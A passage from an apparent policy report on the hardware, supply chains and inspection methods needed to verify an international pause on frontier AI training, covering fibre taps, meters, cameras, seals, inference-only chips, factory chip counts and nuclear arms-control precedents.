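CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* shows that the permitted loss of light on a link fell from 12.5 dB for 10-megabit Ethernet in 1982 to 1.5 dB for 100-gigabit Ethernet in 2010. According to NEOX Networks, a splitter that diverts 30% of the light causes a loss of about 2 dB on the working link. That loss alone exceeds the 100-gigabit limit.

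Cankaya calculates that backend links between pods, which use single-mode fibre, could usually spare 5% or 10% of their light. Many shorter links inside a pod use cheaper multimode fibre and could spare only 5%, and only if the cable ran between machines without patch panels. Profitap lists splitters that divert 30% to 50% of the light, and the smallest share NEOX Networks offers is 10%. A verifier might therefore have to special-order 5% splitters, even though the technology is simple.

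### Competition for transceivers and lasers

A verifier would compete most directly with AI data centres for transceivers. InnoLight and Eoptolink of China and Coherent of the United States are among the main makers, so both countries have domestic suppliers. The lasers, signal-processing chips and silicon photonics (optical circuits made on silicon wafers) in a transceiver come from separate factories (Cisco, 2026), and a shortage of any of these can delay the finished part.

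Lumentum, an American laser maker, told investors in late 2025 that demand for its fastest lasers exceeded supply. That evidence is a year old, and laser makers have been expanding production. Few current lead times are public, so anyone planning a retrofit would need quotations from suppliers before relying on a delivery date.

Frontend taps would add little to the demand for transceivers. Cankaya's example pod has 512 ports, each running at 400 gigabits a second, for backend links to other pods. The site's 391 pods would need about 200,000 transceivers for these ports alone. 9,400 hashing devices with two transceivers each would need 18,800, and merging the links would cut this to about 2,300.

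Merged frontend links could also use slower parts, since a 10-gigabit connection has ample bandwidth for a pod that serves text. Transceivers at this speed use older lasers, which don't require the same production capacity as those in the newest AI networks. A verifier facing a shortage could therefore start with slow frontend links and add backend taps later.

Backend taps would strain supply much more. Cankaya allows 64 transceivers per pod, each running at 400 gigabits a second, to monitor the links to storage. That comes to about 25,000 at the example site and 2.5 million for 10 million accelerators. Sampling the links between pods would also require one optical circuit switch per pod, at an estimated $10,000 to $15,000 each. Google already uses such switches in its TPU networks. Cankaya considers them a potential bottleneck, although rising market forecasts suggest that makers may expand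 production.

A pause might ease the shortage if it stopped construction of new training clusters. Operators that disconnected their pods from one another would also have many used transceivers to spare. The prover could reuse these in its own equipment, but a verifier should not put them in its taps, because each contains a complex signal-processing chip that could hide unwanted functions.

Fibre supply is a smaller concern because a tap usually needs only short connecting cables, even though AI data centres use enormous amounts of fibre. Tight supply would delay new data centres more than retrofits of existing ones.

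### Power meters

Large data centres already have billing meters because utilities charge them for electricity. Suppliers of industrial meters include Schneider Electric (France), Siemens (Germany), Landis+Gyr (Switzerland) and Itron (United States). The better models measure energy to within 0.2% or 0.5%. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, a 0.2% error corresponds to the power used by about 200 of them. The error in estimating computation from electricity use is likely to be much larger.

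Installing one meter per pod would take about 39,000 meters for 10 million accelerators. American utilities alone have installed more than 100 million digital meters, although most are simple household models. If a suitable industrial meter and its sensors cost $3,000, the 391 meters at the example site would cost about $1.2 million, or 0.03% of the assumed hardware cost.

Rack-level meters are also standard products. Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Eaton and Legrand sell power strips that measure the electricity used by a rack or by each socket. Nvidia's newest racks instead distribute power through a shared metal bar, and the power supplies report their own readings. The prover controls the software that handles those readings, so a verifier would want separate sensors. Some sensors clip around a cable while it stays connected, so they are quick to fit, but they tend to be less accurate than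 those that electricians install during a shutdown.

### Cameras and seals

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors with access to data centres could count chips and set up security cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. The supply of cameras supports this. At four cameras per pod, the example site would need about 1,560, and a fleet of 10 million accelerators would need about 156,000. Makers sell tens of millions of cameras a year, often for a few hundred dollars each, and distributors usually keep standard models in stock.

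Trust will limit the choice of camera more than price or volume. Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest makers, are Chinese, and American law bars federal agencies from buying their video equipment. China would have similar doubts about cameras from the United States or its allies. A modern camera is also a small networked computer, so it could leak images the prover wants to keep secret or show the verifier an old recording. For this reason, nuclear inspectors use specially built cameras.

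Seals are even cheaper. Shipping companies use millions of numbered metal bolts to close freight containers, and each bolt typically costs a few dollars or less. If inspectors put 16 seals on each pod, the example site would need about 6,300 seals, and 10 million accelerators would need about 630,000.

Most commercial seals are designed to deter thieves who have little time. Security researchers have opened and reclosed many types without leaving marks that a routine check would catch. To detect tampering by a government, a verifier needs seals with patterns that are very hard to copy, and inspectors who can compare each seal with its original record. Sales of freight seals therefore provide little evidence about how quickly manufacturers could supply these seals.

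### Who could install the equipment

Data-centre owners divide construction among several trades, most of which already do work close to what a verifier would need.

| Trade | Current work | Possible work during a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Server assemblers | Build, connect and test racks before delivery | Fit taps and sensors to new pods |
| Cabling contractors | Install fibre and measure its losses | Fit taps to existing links |
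| Electrical contractors | Install power supplies and meters | Add meters for each pod |
| Security installers | Fit cameras and door alarms | Install approved cameras |

Server assemblers are best placed to equip new hardware. Supermicro, for example, sells a unit of 32 servers and 256 accelerators with its network, and could include taps in the same order. Cankaya estimates that buying transceivers suitable for taps from the start adds about 0.1% to the cost of a data centre, while replacing them later adds about 1%. But most assemblers work only on equipment that has not yet reached the customer, so they would help less with hardware that is already installed.

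Cabling contractors could do much of the retrofit. Corning's *EDGE8® Solutions TAP Module* describes splitters built into the main cabling and separate units for customers who want to tap only a few links. Another Corning guide explains that adding a separate unit to an existing network requires an extra housing and new connecting cables. Installing one interrupts the link, so the operator has to move work off the affected machines first.

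Contractors would first add up the expected losses from the fibre, connectors and splitter, a calculation that Siemon, another cabling company, describes in its guidance. They would then clean and inspect the connectors and measure how much light reaches the receiver. Profitap's *Validating Fiber Links for Network Monitoring* warns that the calculation alone cannot guarantee a reliable link. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which received light varied widely, and expects a loss of even 0.5 dB to cause noticeably more failures across a large fleet. The contractors would therefore have to test every link they tapped.

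There may be few sites with taps that a verifier could reuse. Garland Technology's *Is AI Infrastructure Developing a Dangerous Blind Spot?* (2026) argues that network monitoring has not kept pace with the growth of AI data centres. Garland sells taps and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim is consistent with Cankaya's account of how little outsiders know about traffic at these sites.

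The number of workers needed to install the taps should be manageable at a single site. If a two-person crew could fit and test ten taps a day, ten crews would finish 3,130 tap points in just over six weeks. Delays in moving customers' work or replacing faulty connectors would make the job take longer.

A contractor hired by the prover could leave a link untapped, by mistake or on instruction. Subsentio installs, tests and certifies its own probes, but a verifier's company could not expect the same freedom inside a rival's data centre. The prover's contractors could instead do the physical work while inspectors watched, checked the route of each cable and repeated the light measurements. The inspectors would then seal the housing. Ten crews working at once might need ten inspection teams, whose members would need networking skills and security clearance from the host country.

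## Industry data on chip factories and memory makers

Makers of taps, meters and cameras buy chips from factories that also serve phone, car and computer companies. A pause on frontier training would help them only if it freed factories that can make the chips they need. Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and newer processes have smaller numbers. Current AI accelerators mostly use 3 to 5 nm processes, while most monitoring parts use processes of 28 nm or older, known as mature nodes.

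### The chips inside monitoring equipment

The process generations in this table are typical, and individual products vary.

| Part | Process generation | Main makers and factories | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 7 to 28 nm | AMD (made by TSMC), Altera (Intel and TSMC), Lattice, Microchip; Pango, Anlogic and Gowin in China | Few public figures; a small market |
| Microcontrollers | 28 to 180 nm | Infineon, NXP, Renesas, STMicroelectronics and Microchip, in their own factories and at TSMC, UMC and GlobalFoundries | Probably adequate for a small order |
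| Security chips, which store secret keys | 40 to 90 nm | Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics | Probably adequate |
| Metering chips | 110 nm and older | Analog Devices, Texas Instruments, STMicroelectronics | Probably adequate |
| Image sensors | 22 to 90 nm | Sony in Japan, Samsung in South Korea, OmniVision through contract factories | Probably adequate |
| DRAM, the working memory of computers | 10 to 20 nm | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron; CXMT in China | Short |
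| Flash memory | Described by number of layers | Samsung, SK Hynix, Kioxia, Micron; YMTC in China | Tight |
| Hard drives | Magnetic discs | Seagate, Western Digital, Toshiba | Tight for the largest drives |

The "probably adequate" entries rest on the size of these markets and not on current delivery times, which suppliers seldom publish.

Monitoring equipment would need little silicon. Factories print chips on wafers, discs that are usually 300 millimetres across. If each chip has an area of A square millimetres, a wafer holds about

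π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

chips, where the second term subtracts the incomplete ones at the edge. An FPGA of 300 square millimetres fits about 197 times, and if 70% of them work, a wafer yields about 138. The next table applies this method to a fleet of 10 million accelerators, using the quantities from the earlier examples. The chip areas are assumptions, as is a yield of 90% for everything except FPGAs.

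| Part | Number needed | Chip area (mm²) | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs, with taps on every link | 940,000 | 300 | 6,800 |
| FPGAs, with merged links | 117,000 | 300 | 850 |
| Microcontrollers, one per accelerator | 10 million | 10 | 1,600 |
| Image sensors, four per pod | 156,000 | 30 | 80 |
| Metering chips, one per pod | 39,000 | 10 | Under 10 |

A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so even the biggest order would occupy one for only days or weeks. FPGAs are still the hardest item to source, because the order would be large for such a small market and the makers would also have to find packaging and testing capacity.

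Monitoring would take a larger share of world production for hard drives than for any other component. By the earlier upper estimate, storing a year of plaintext for 10 million accelerators would take 126 exabytes (126 million terabytes), or 4.5 million 28-terabyte drives. Hard-drive makers ship very roughly 1,500 exabytes a year, so this would be about 8% of their output. Sending ten tokens in each message would cut that share to about 1%.

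DRAM is scarce, but taps would need little of it. If each of 940,000 hashing devices had 16 gigabytes of buffer memory, they would need about 15 million gigabytes, the same amount as in 52,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The recomputation clusters need far more memory per machine, but the parties could build them from accelerators already in the fleet.

### What accelerator production uses

An accelerator needs advanced logic dies to do the computing, stacks of HBM to hold the data, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value and more than 90% of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process. They used only about 12% of advanced logic production.

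Those shares come from a model, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and chip designers do not report unit sales. Epoch AI inferred the number of accelerators from revenue and converted it into materials using estimated die sizes and yields. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower packaging share, roughly 80% to 85%, after TSMC's expansion eased the shortage during 2025. In both sources, AI uses most of the HBM and packaging but only a small part of advanced logic.

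Stopping accelerator production would therefore free mainly HBM and packaging lines. No existing monitoring device needs HBM, and the chips in these devices use ordinary packages, except for some of the largest FPGAs, which join several dies with the same kind of packaging as an accelerator. A mid-range FPGA of the sort Cankaya proposes for taps does not need that packaging.

The freed logic lines would help only slightly more. About 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in Epoch AI's estimate is roughly 400,000 wafers, almost 60 times as many as the FPGAs in the example require. But FPGA makers designed their products for older processes, and moving a design to a 3 nm line means redrawing the circuits, paying for new masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and testing the result. Phone and computer companies would be ready to use the lines much sooner.

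Factories also cannot easily turn an accelerator line into a microcontroller line. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures that chipmaking takes more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. It adds that a plant needs complete production lines that engineers have tested with the product, along with service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment.

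The conversion times below are rough estimates that assume cooperative owners.

| Freed capacity | Monitoring parts it could make | Time to first parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 nm logic lines | No existing part; possibly a new hashing chip | About two years, including design |
| Advanced packaging | The largest FPGAs | A few months if the FPGA maker already uses that process |
| HBM lines | Ordinary DRAM for buffers and servers | Several months to a year |
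| Mature lines that make power chips for AI servers | Some microcontrollers and metering chips | Four to six months for a chip already qualified at that factory; a year or more otherwise |
| Package substrates, the small boards under large chips | Substrates for FPGAs | A few months |

The last two rows may matter more than the well-known shortages. AI servers contain many power-control chips from mature production lines, and large FPGAs use substrates similar to those in accelerators. Stopping production of these servers could shorten the wait for both the chips and the substrates. A verifier would benefit mainly from better access to these minor parts and from cheaper DRAM.

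HBM is the best candidate for large-scale conversion because each stack consists of DRAM dies. A memory maker could use much of the same equipment to make ordinary DRAM, skipping the steps of drilling connections through the dies and stacking them. Micron has said HBM uses about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. If HBM used a fifth of all DRAM wafers, switching those wafers to ordinary DRAM would raise ordinary DRAM output by 25%.

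### Whether the factories would have room

A pause that stopped training but allowed chip production might free almost no manufacturing capacity for verification hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6% after Amodei's September essay. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the newspaper that a pause would cause no "material slowdown", because current models could continue to serve customers.

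Growth in usage supports this view. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Google's AI products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. That is a 330-fold increase, although tokens differ in cost and some of the growth comes from models that write longer answers.

Developers would have spare accelerators when training stopped, but probably not for long. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option for a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. A company that had divided its capacity equally between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could double its inference capacity immediately. If demand grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for inference capacity, it would absorb the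 extra capacity in about five and a half months. Chip orders might dip during those months and then recover.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that demand keeps growing without better models. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, argues that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that only a few can make full use of the most capable models. Software also becomes more efficient, so the same amount of use needs fewer chips over time.

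Coignion and colleagues estimate that AI video used about 72,600 GPUs in 2026. If usage and video quality stayed at their 2026 level, that fleet would shrink by about half by 2030. In their main growth scenario, it would grow to 44 times its 2026 size, or about 3.2 million GPUs, and in a mass-adoption scenario it would reach 14.9 million. Neither growth scenario is a forecast, since they deliberately chose modest growth for the first and present the second as an illustration. Even so, the range is too wide for a verifier to assume that chip factories will be idle.

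In August 2026, SK Hynix, the South Korean company that makes HBM alongside Samsung and Micron, forecast memory shortages through 2030. In May, Epoch AI had expected the bottleneck to last through 2027, with all three HBM makers effectively sold out. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and some of its lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on wafers.

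SK Hynix has a commercial reason to predict a long shortage, since customers who believe it will sign longer contracts at higher prices. The forecast is also for a world in which AI companies keep building, so it provides little evidence about a pause that halted accelerator production. Such a pause would immediately remove the largest source of HBM demand. HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025.

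A verifier's memory order would be too small to affect the shortage, but a small buyer often waits longest when supply is tight. Governments could solve this by placing the order themselves and giving it legal priority, or by asking cloud companies to release some of their stock. Either should provide a modest quantity of DRAM faster than converting a factory would.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would change what the factories make. They include the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all of the University of California, Berkeley. Fithian and Holliday explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus, and all three wrote a summary for Project Syndicate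 that Mint published.

Under the plan, states stop the production of chips that can train frontier models, and factories instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. As the new chips arrive, owners phase out the old ones so that nobody can use them to restart the race. The pause might last ten years or more. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want it, provided each can confirm that the other complies.

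Some research could continue in what Eichengreen and his co-authors call scientific preserves, which are internationally governed sites where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. These sites would need the most intensive monitoring because their equipment could also train a forbidden model.

Inference-only chips would take time to produce, so the plan has to control existing chips in the meantime. Fithian proposes that inspectors find and register the vast majority of training-capable chips, check that they are not training, and confirm that operators have arranged them to make training difficult. He acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to make robust. Retrofits are therefore most urgent in the first years of the hardwired pause.

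One option for the old fleet is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* points out that such limits rely only on metadata about communication, while network taps analyse its content. The limits are therefore simpler to build and less intrusive. They could protect against ordinary training until the verifier had taps, though they would be less effective against training methods that need little communication.

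The switch would also leave many unfinished accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator ships about 16 weeks after its logic dies are made, with packaging at about eight weeks. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, completing 16 weeks of production would add about 44% to the fleet. An agreement would have to specify whether factories may finish these chips and, if not, who would monitor the dies.

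### How a chip can be limited to inference

Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations needed for training, and that makers could also set it to run only approved models. For example, the chip could reject any weights without an approved digital signature, which would block the new weights that training produces.

A stricter method builds the weights into the silicon. The Canadian company Taalas does this, and its first product, the HC1, contains Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the weights sit in permanent read-only memory, while a smaller writable memory holds the current conversation and optional adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200. Nobody had published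 an independent test when AI Central wrote about the chip.

The HC1 avoids the scarcest parts of accelerator production. TSMC makes it on a 6 nm process, and it uses neither HBM nor advanced packaging. But the chip is very large, at 815 square millimetres, and stores only a very small model. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need 125 chips, or about two full wafers even if every chip worked. A newer process or less precise weights would reduce the number of chips needed.

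Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports the agreed purchase and quotes analysts who consider inflexibility the main risk, since a customer who wants a newer model has to buy new hardware. Taalas can adapt the design to another model by changing only two metal layers, but it can't change a chip that has left the factory. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that chips tied to one model are unattractive today because frontier models change so often, and that a pause would slow that turnover and keep the chips useful for longer.

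A chip sold for inference may also be able to train models. NVIDIA (2026) introduced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of inference accelerators designed for fast responses. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Groq's chips keep the weights in fast memory on the die instead of HBM, and Nvidia pairs them with GPUs that process the user's prompt. Cerebras, another supplier of inference hardware, makes wafer-sized chips that can also train models. An agreement would therefore need a technical test of what a chip can do, rather than relying on its marketing category.

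Fixed weights would also make reinforcement learning harder to hide, because a hardwired chip would keep producing answers from the original model. Those answers could still help train a different model at a hidden site, so the verifier would still have some reason to check the chip's output.

### Competition for engineers, design slots and capacity

Inference-only chips and monitoring parts would mostly use different factories. The inference-only chips would probably need processes of 3 to 6 nm, while microcontrollers, metering chips and image sensors are made on mature production lines. The main overlap is in advanced FPGAs. TSMC's 6 nm process, which Taalas uses, belongs to the same family as the 7 nm process used for some of AMD's newest FPGAs. The older 16 nm FPGAs would avoid that overlap and should be fast enough for frontend taps.

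The effect on memory depends on which inference-only design the parties choose. Restricted versions of today's accelerators would still need HBM, so the memory shortage might continue. Hardwired chips would free the HBM lines but need much more logic capacity. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck anyway as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to 3 nm.

Competition for specialists looks more serious. A verifier needs specialists who can examine a chip for hidden functions, whether it is a guarantee processor or an inference-only accelerator. If governments asked the same few laboratories to certify both, the larger chip could occupy them for years. The Jalapeño team had fewer than 100 people, which suggests that competition for ordinary design engineers is a smaller problem.

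Chip companies also have limited opportunities to change a design, because each generation has a date after which they accept no new features. Adding training restrictions and monitoring circuits to the same generation would use one opportunity instead of two, but a flaw in the restrictions could then delay the monitoring. A separate monitoring chip on the board would avoid this risk.

Another conflict is between inspection and secrecy. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript*, Richard Ho says OpenAI designed its own inference chip partly because sharing research about its models with an outside chip company would lead to leaks. An inspector who studied such a chip could learn some of the same secrets. If a model were hardwired into the chip, those secrets would include its weights, which a well-equipped laboratory might recover by taking a sample apart. The parties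 could limit this risk by hardwiring models whose weights are already public, or by examining samples only in a jointly controlled room.

### Objections and replies

Fithian argues that cheating would be hard to hide because of its scale. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A business that buys $10 million of computers also has a strong tax reason to declare them, which creates a record. The Mint article adds that going well beyond current models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

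If each of the 100,000 chips used to train Astra counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, together they made up about 0.6% of a fleet of 40 million H100-equivalents. 500,000 such chips would make up about 3%, so a census would have to find about 97% of the world's capacity to rule out a hidden stock of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, though many may belong to small companies.

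Smuggling cases also weaken the argument from paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the October arrest of a Californian server dealer. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million reached China through Malaysia and Singapore under false documents. The paper also cites an estimate that Nvidia GPUs worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $40,000 each, that rate would amount to about 100,000 accelerators a year. Investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records, but only months or years later.

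A smuggler would still have to assemble the chips. A single site with 100,000 accelerators would draw at least 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. Spreading the chips over small sites would help to hide them but make training slower and less efficient. Fithian's case is stronger against one large secret data centre than against many small ones.

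*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years at the lowest rate, or about 1,700 after one year at the highest. A pause would probably slow this progress, though nobody knows by how much, because it would reduce the computing power available for experiments.

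Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that cheating could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient, and say that how long the pause could last depends on this. Barnett thinks a restriction lasting more than a few months would also need limits on AI research. Without such limits, a ten-year pause looks optimistic, because even a 3-fold efficiency gain each year would cut the computation needed almost 60,000-fold over the decade.

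Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could find better algorithms through inference alone. Holliday replies to a narrower version of this worry, saying that inference-only chips would stop an AI system from training its successor, just as they would stop a person. The system could still design a more efficient training method for someone to use on hidden chips. Allowing only approved models to run would help if the approvers excluded models with strong research abilities.

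*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rivals and finds that it becomes more fragile as computing capacity grows, because a country that cheated later would have more chips and could surpass the most advanced pre-pause AI in less time. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible for almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that cheap monitoring equipment could determine whether a pause lasts.

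The hardwired pause partly addresses this objection, because new capacity would be useless for training and the stock of training-capable chips would shrink. That benefit starts only when factories stop making the old chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors also argue that a country tempted to cheat would have to weigh an immediate gain against larger losses if the agreement collapsed.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, written before the proposal, argues that four more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognised five. Eichengreen and his co-authors view the history of nuclear containment more favourably and conclude that an agreement is worth trying. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, harder than any technical problem.

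The authors also acknowledge that governments may lack the patience for a long pause, and that the developers of the last approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulation limits their power. Fithian concedes that outsiders could slow a superpower that refused to join, but that forcing it to stop would be much harder.

### Counting chips at the factory

Few companies can make accelerators and their key components, which makes accelerators scarce but also makes new ones easier to count. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, that three companies make HBM, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. They propose following each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Barnett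 also considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

Inspectors could check the count at several points. A B300 contains eight stacks of HBM, so a packaging plant that received 8 million stacks could make at most 1 million B300s. If the plant declared 900,000, inspectors would look for the remaining 800,000 stacks in its stores or among its rejects.

Several counts need to be compared because many chips fail testing, and a factory could report good dies as faulty. If 400,000 wafers each carried about 60 large dies, a one-percentage-point error in the reported yield could hide 240,000 good dies. These would be of little use without HBM and packaging, so the later counts should expose a large diversion.

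The method works less well for designs without HBM. Hardwired chips need no HBM or advanced packaging, and neither do Cerebras's chips, which can be used for training. For these, inspectors would have to count wafers and control the masks. They could seal the approved mask sets and record each time the factory used one. Taalas's approach would make this easier, since a new model requires new masks for only two layers and inspectors could approve the other masks once.

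Production lines that make AI accelerators can continue to make chips for phones and computers. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states could monitor all the relevant factories with minimal effect on consumer hardware. Inspectors at most advanced factories would therefore have to tell accelerators from other products, which would be easier because accelerator dies are large.

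Stockpiles built before the agreement are the main gap. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American controls closed the market. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 875,000 accelerators. Chinese companies have probably used many of these stacks since, but a count that began today would still need an opening inventory of memory and dies.

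### What Chinese factories could supply

China makes few accelerators compared with the number American companies get from Taiwan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American export policy would allow Chinese buyers just under 1 million Nvidia H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, which implies domestic output below 500,000. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (2025), the former American official Chris McGuire says that Huawei is probably stuck at 7 nm and that its best chip at the time was slightly worse than an H100 on paper.

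Low output makes Chinese production less of a threat to a pause, but inspectors would still have to count chips at the factories of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, as well as in Taiwan. A few hundred thousand accelerators a year would be enough for a large training run, and Chinese factories do not depend on TSMC. Fithian says China has come closest to building a complete domestic supply chain, though it still needs some foreign components.

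China is much better placed to make monitoring parts than accelerators. Its factories produce large volumes of mature-node chips, and Chinese companies sell microcontrollers, security chips, metering chips and image sensors. If China supplied one of the three hashing devices at each tap point, it would need about 313,000 FPGAs for 10 million accelerators. Making them would take about 1,500 wafers, assuming 200-square-millimetre dies and a 70% yield.

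Chinese FPGAs at around 28 nm should be fast enough for merged frontend links. Even at 200 megahertz, half the clock speed assumed earlier, a SHA-3 circuit would hash about 9 gigabits a second, so two of them could handle a 10-gigabit link. Backend taps at 400 gigabits a second would be much harder, because these FPGAs probably lack connections that fast. China might have to accept a foreign chip for those taps, or limit its own devices to frontend traffic.

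The prover stores its own plaintext, so a Chinese data centre could use DRAM from CXMT and flash drives from YMTC without the United States having to trust them. But no Chinese company is a major hard drive maker, and flash costs several times as much for the same capacity, so Chinese provers would have a strong reason to negotiate a short storage period or import hard drives.

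## Arms-control precedents for equipment that both sides can trust

A verifier has to put equipment such as a camera or a network tap inside a rival's data centre. The rival, called the prover, fears that the device will leak its secrets, and the verifier fears that the prover has altered the device to hide violations. A manufacturer's guarantee reassures neither of them if they suspect that a government has influenced the manufacturer.

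Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked since the late 1980s on equipment that both sides can trust. They divide the problem into certification, in which the owner confirms that a device releases only the agreed information, and authentication, in which the inspector gains confidence that its readings are true. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes either task as fairly straightforward alone. The two tasks conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Whoever examines it first cannot rule out a later change by the other side.

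### Cameras and seals that inspectors bring themselves

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to MacArthur and colleagues, in most IAEA inspections the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host then has a chance to certify it.

The agency's traditional seal is a wire closed with a small metal cap. Technicians record the unique marks inside the cap before an inspector fits the seal. The inspector later removes it and sends it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the record. The agency used this design for about half a century before it began introducing a replacement in the early 2020s that inspectors can check on the spot. The agency's surveillance cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings and sign their images cryptographically, so a substituted image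 would fail a check. Work on the current generation of cameras began in the mid-2000s, and installation ran through much of the 2010s.

IAEA safeguards operate at a modest scale. One annual IAEA summary lists 1,563 cameras, 24,800 seals and 1,097 systems for measuring nuclear material, across 1,314 facilities and other locations. In 2021, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, and the IAEA had a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly worked in the field. The IAEA reported just over 1,300 sites for 2024, so the number has changed little.

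The IAEA can bring its own equipment partly because much of what it monitors is not secret. MacArthur and colleagues point out that ordinary measurements work well for nuclear waste and spent fuel, where both sides can see all the data. A state loses little if a foreign camera films its spent-fuel pond, but an AI company could lose a model worth billions of dollars if a foreign tap leaked its weights. The IAEA's experience is therefore a good guide to using seals and cameras that watch doors and racks, but it is a poor guide to using taps.

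### Portal monitoring at missile factories

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided much of the secrecy problem by watching factory gates. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. In July 1988, American inspectors began work at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors at Magna, in Utah.

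The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors measured and weighed vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and used an American X-ray scanner, CargoScan, to look at an agreed part of the missile inside its canister. The Soviet side could examine equipment that the inspectors brought into the country. But a dispute over the scanner's operation began in March 1990, more than two years after the treaty was signed, and some missiles left the plant unscanned before the two governments settled it.

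Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until it expired in December 2009. The arrangement shows that rivals can accept each other's equipment for two decades when it stays at the site's boundary and is used only to check something narrow. For a pause, the closest equivalents are inspectors who count accelerators as they pass through the doors of a data centre or chip-packaging plant.

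Portal monitoring needed few devices but many people. Stationing thirty resident inspectors at each of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres would take about 1,800 people, more than six times the IAEA's core group. These inspectors would also see only hardware, while data from a forbidden training run could leave the building over a fibre-optic cable.

### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

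Verifying nuclear warheads poses a problem closer to that of network taps. Measuring an object's radiation could confirm that it is a real warhead, but the full measurement would reveal details of its design. Researchers therefore developed information barriers. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines these as technology and procedures that protect classified information while assuring the inspector of an accurate result. A typical device measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light.

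American designers gave priority to secrecy. According to the manual for TRIS, an information barrier from Sandia National Laboratories, the host country had to provide the inspection equipment (quoted in Kütt and Glaser, *Vintage Verification*, 2017). The weakness of this rule, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains, is that a host who builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green at will.

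Britain and Norway began designing equipment together in 2007 and built two prototypes, one in each country, from a shared design and cheap commercial parts, according to Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the first field test took place in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium in a bomb.
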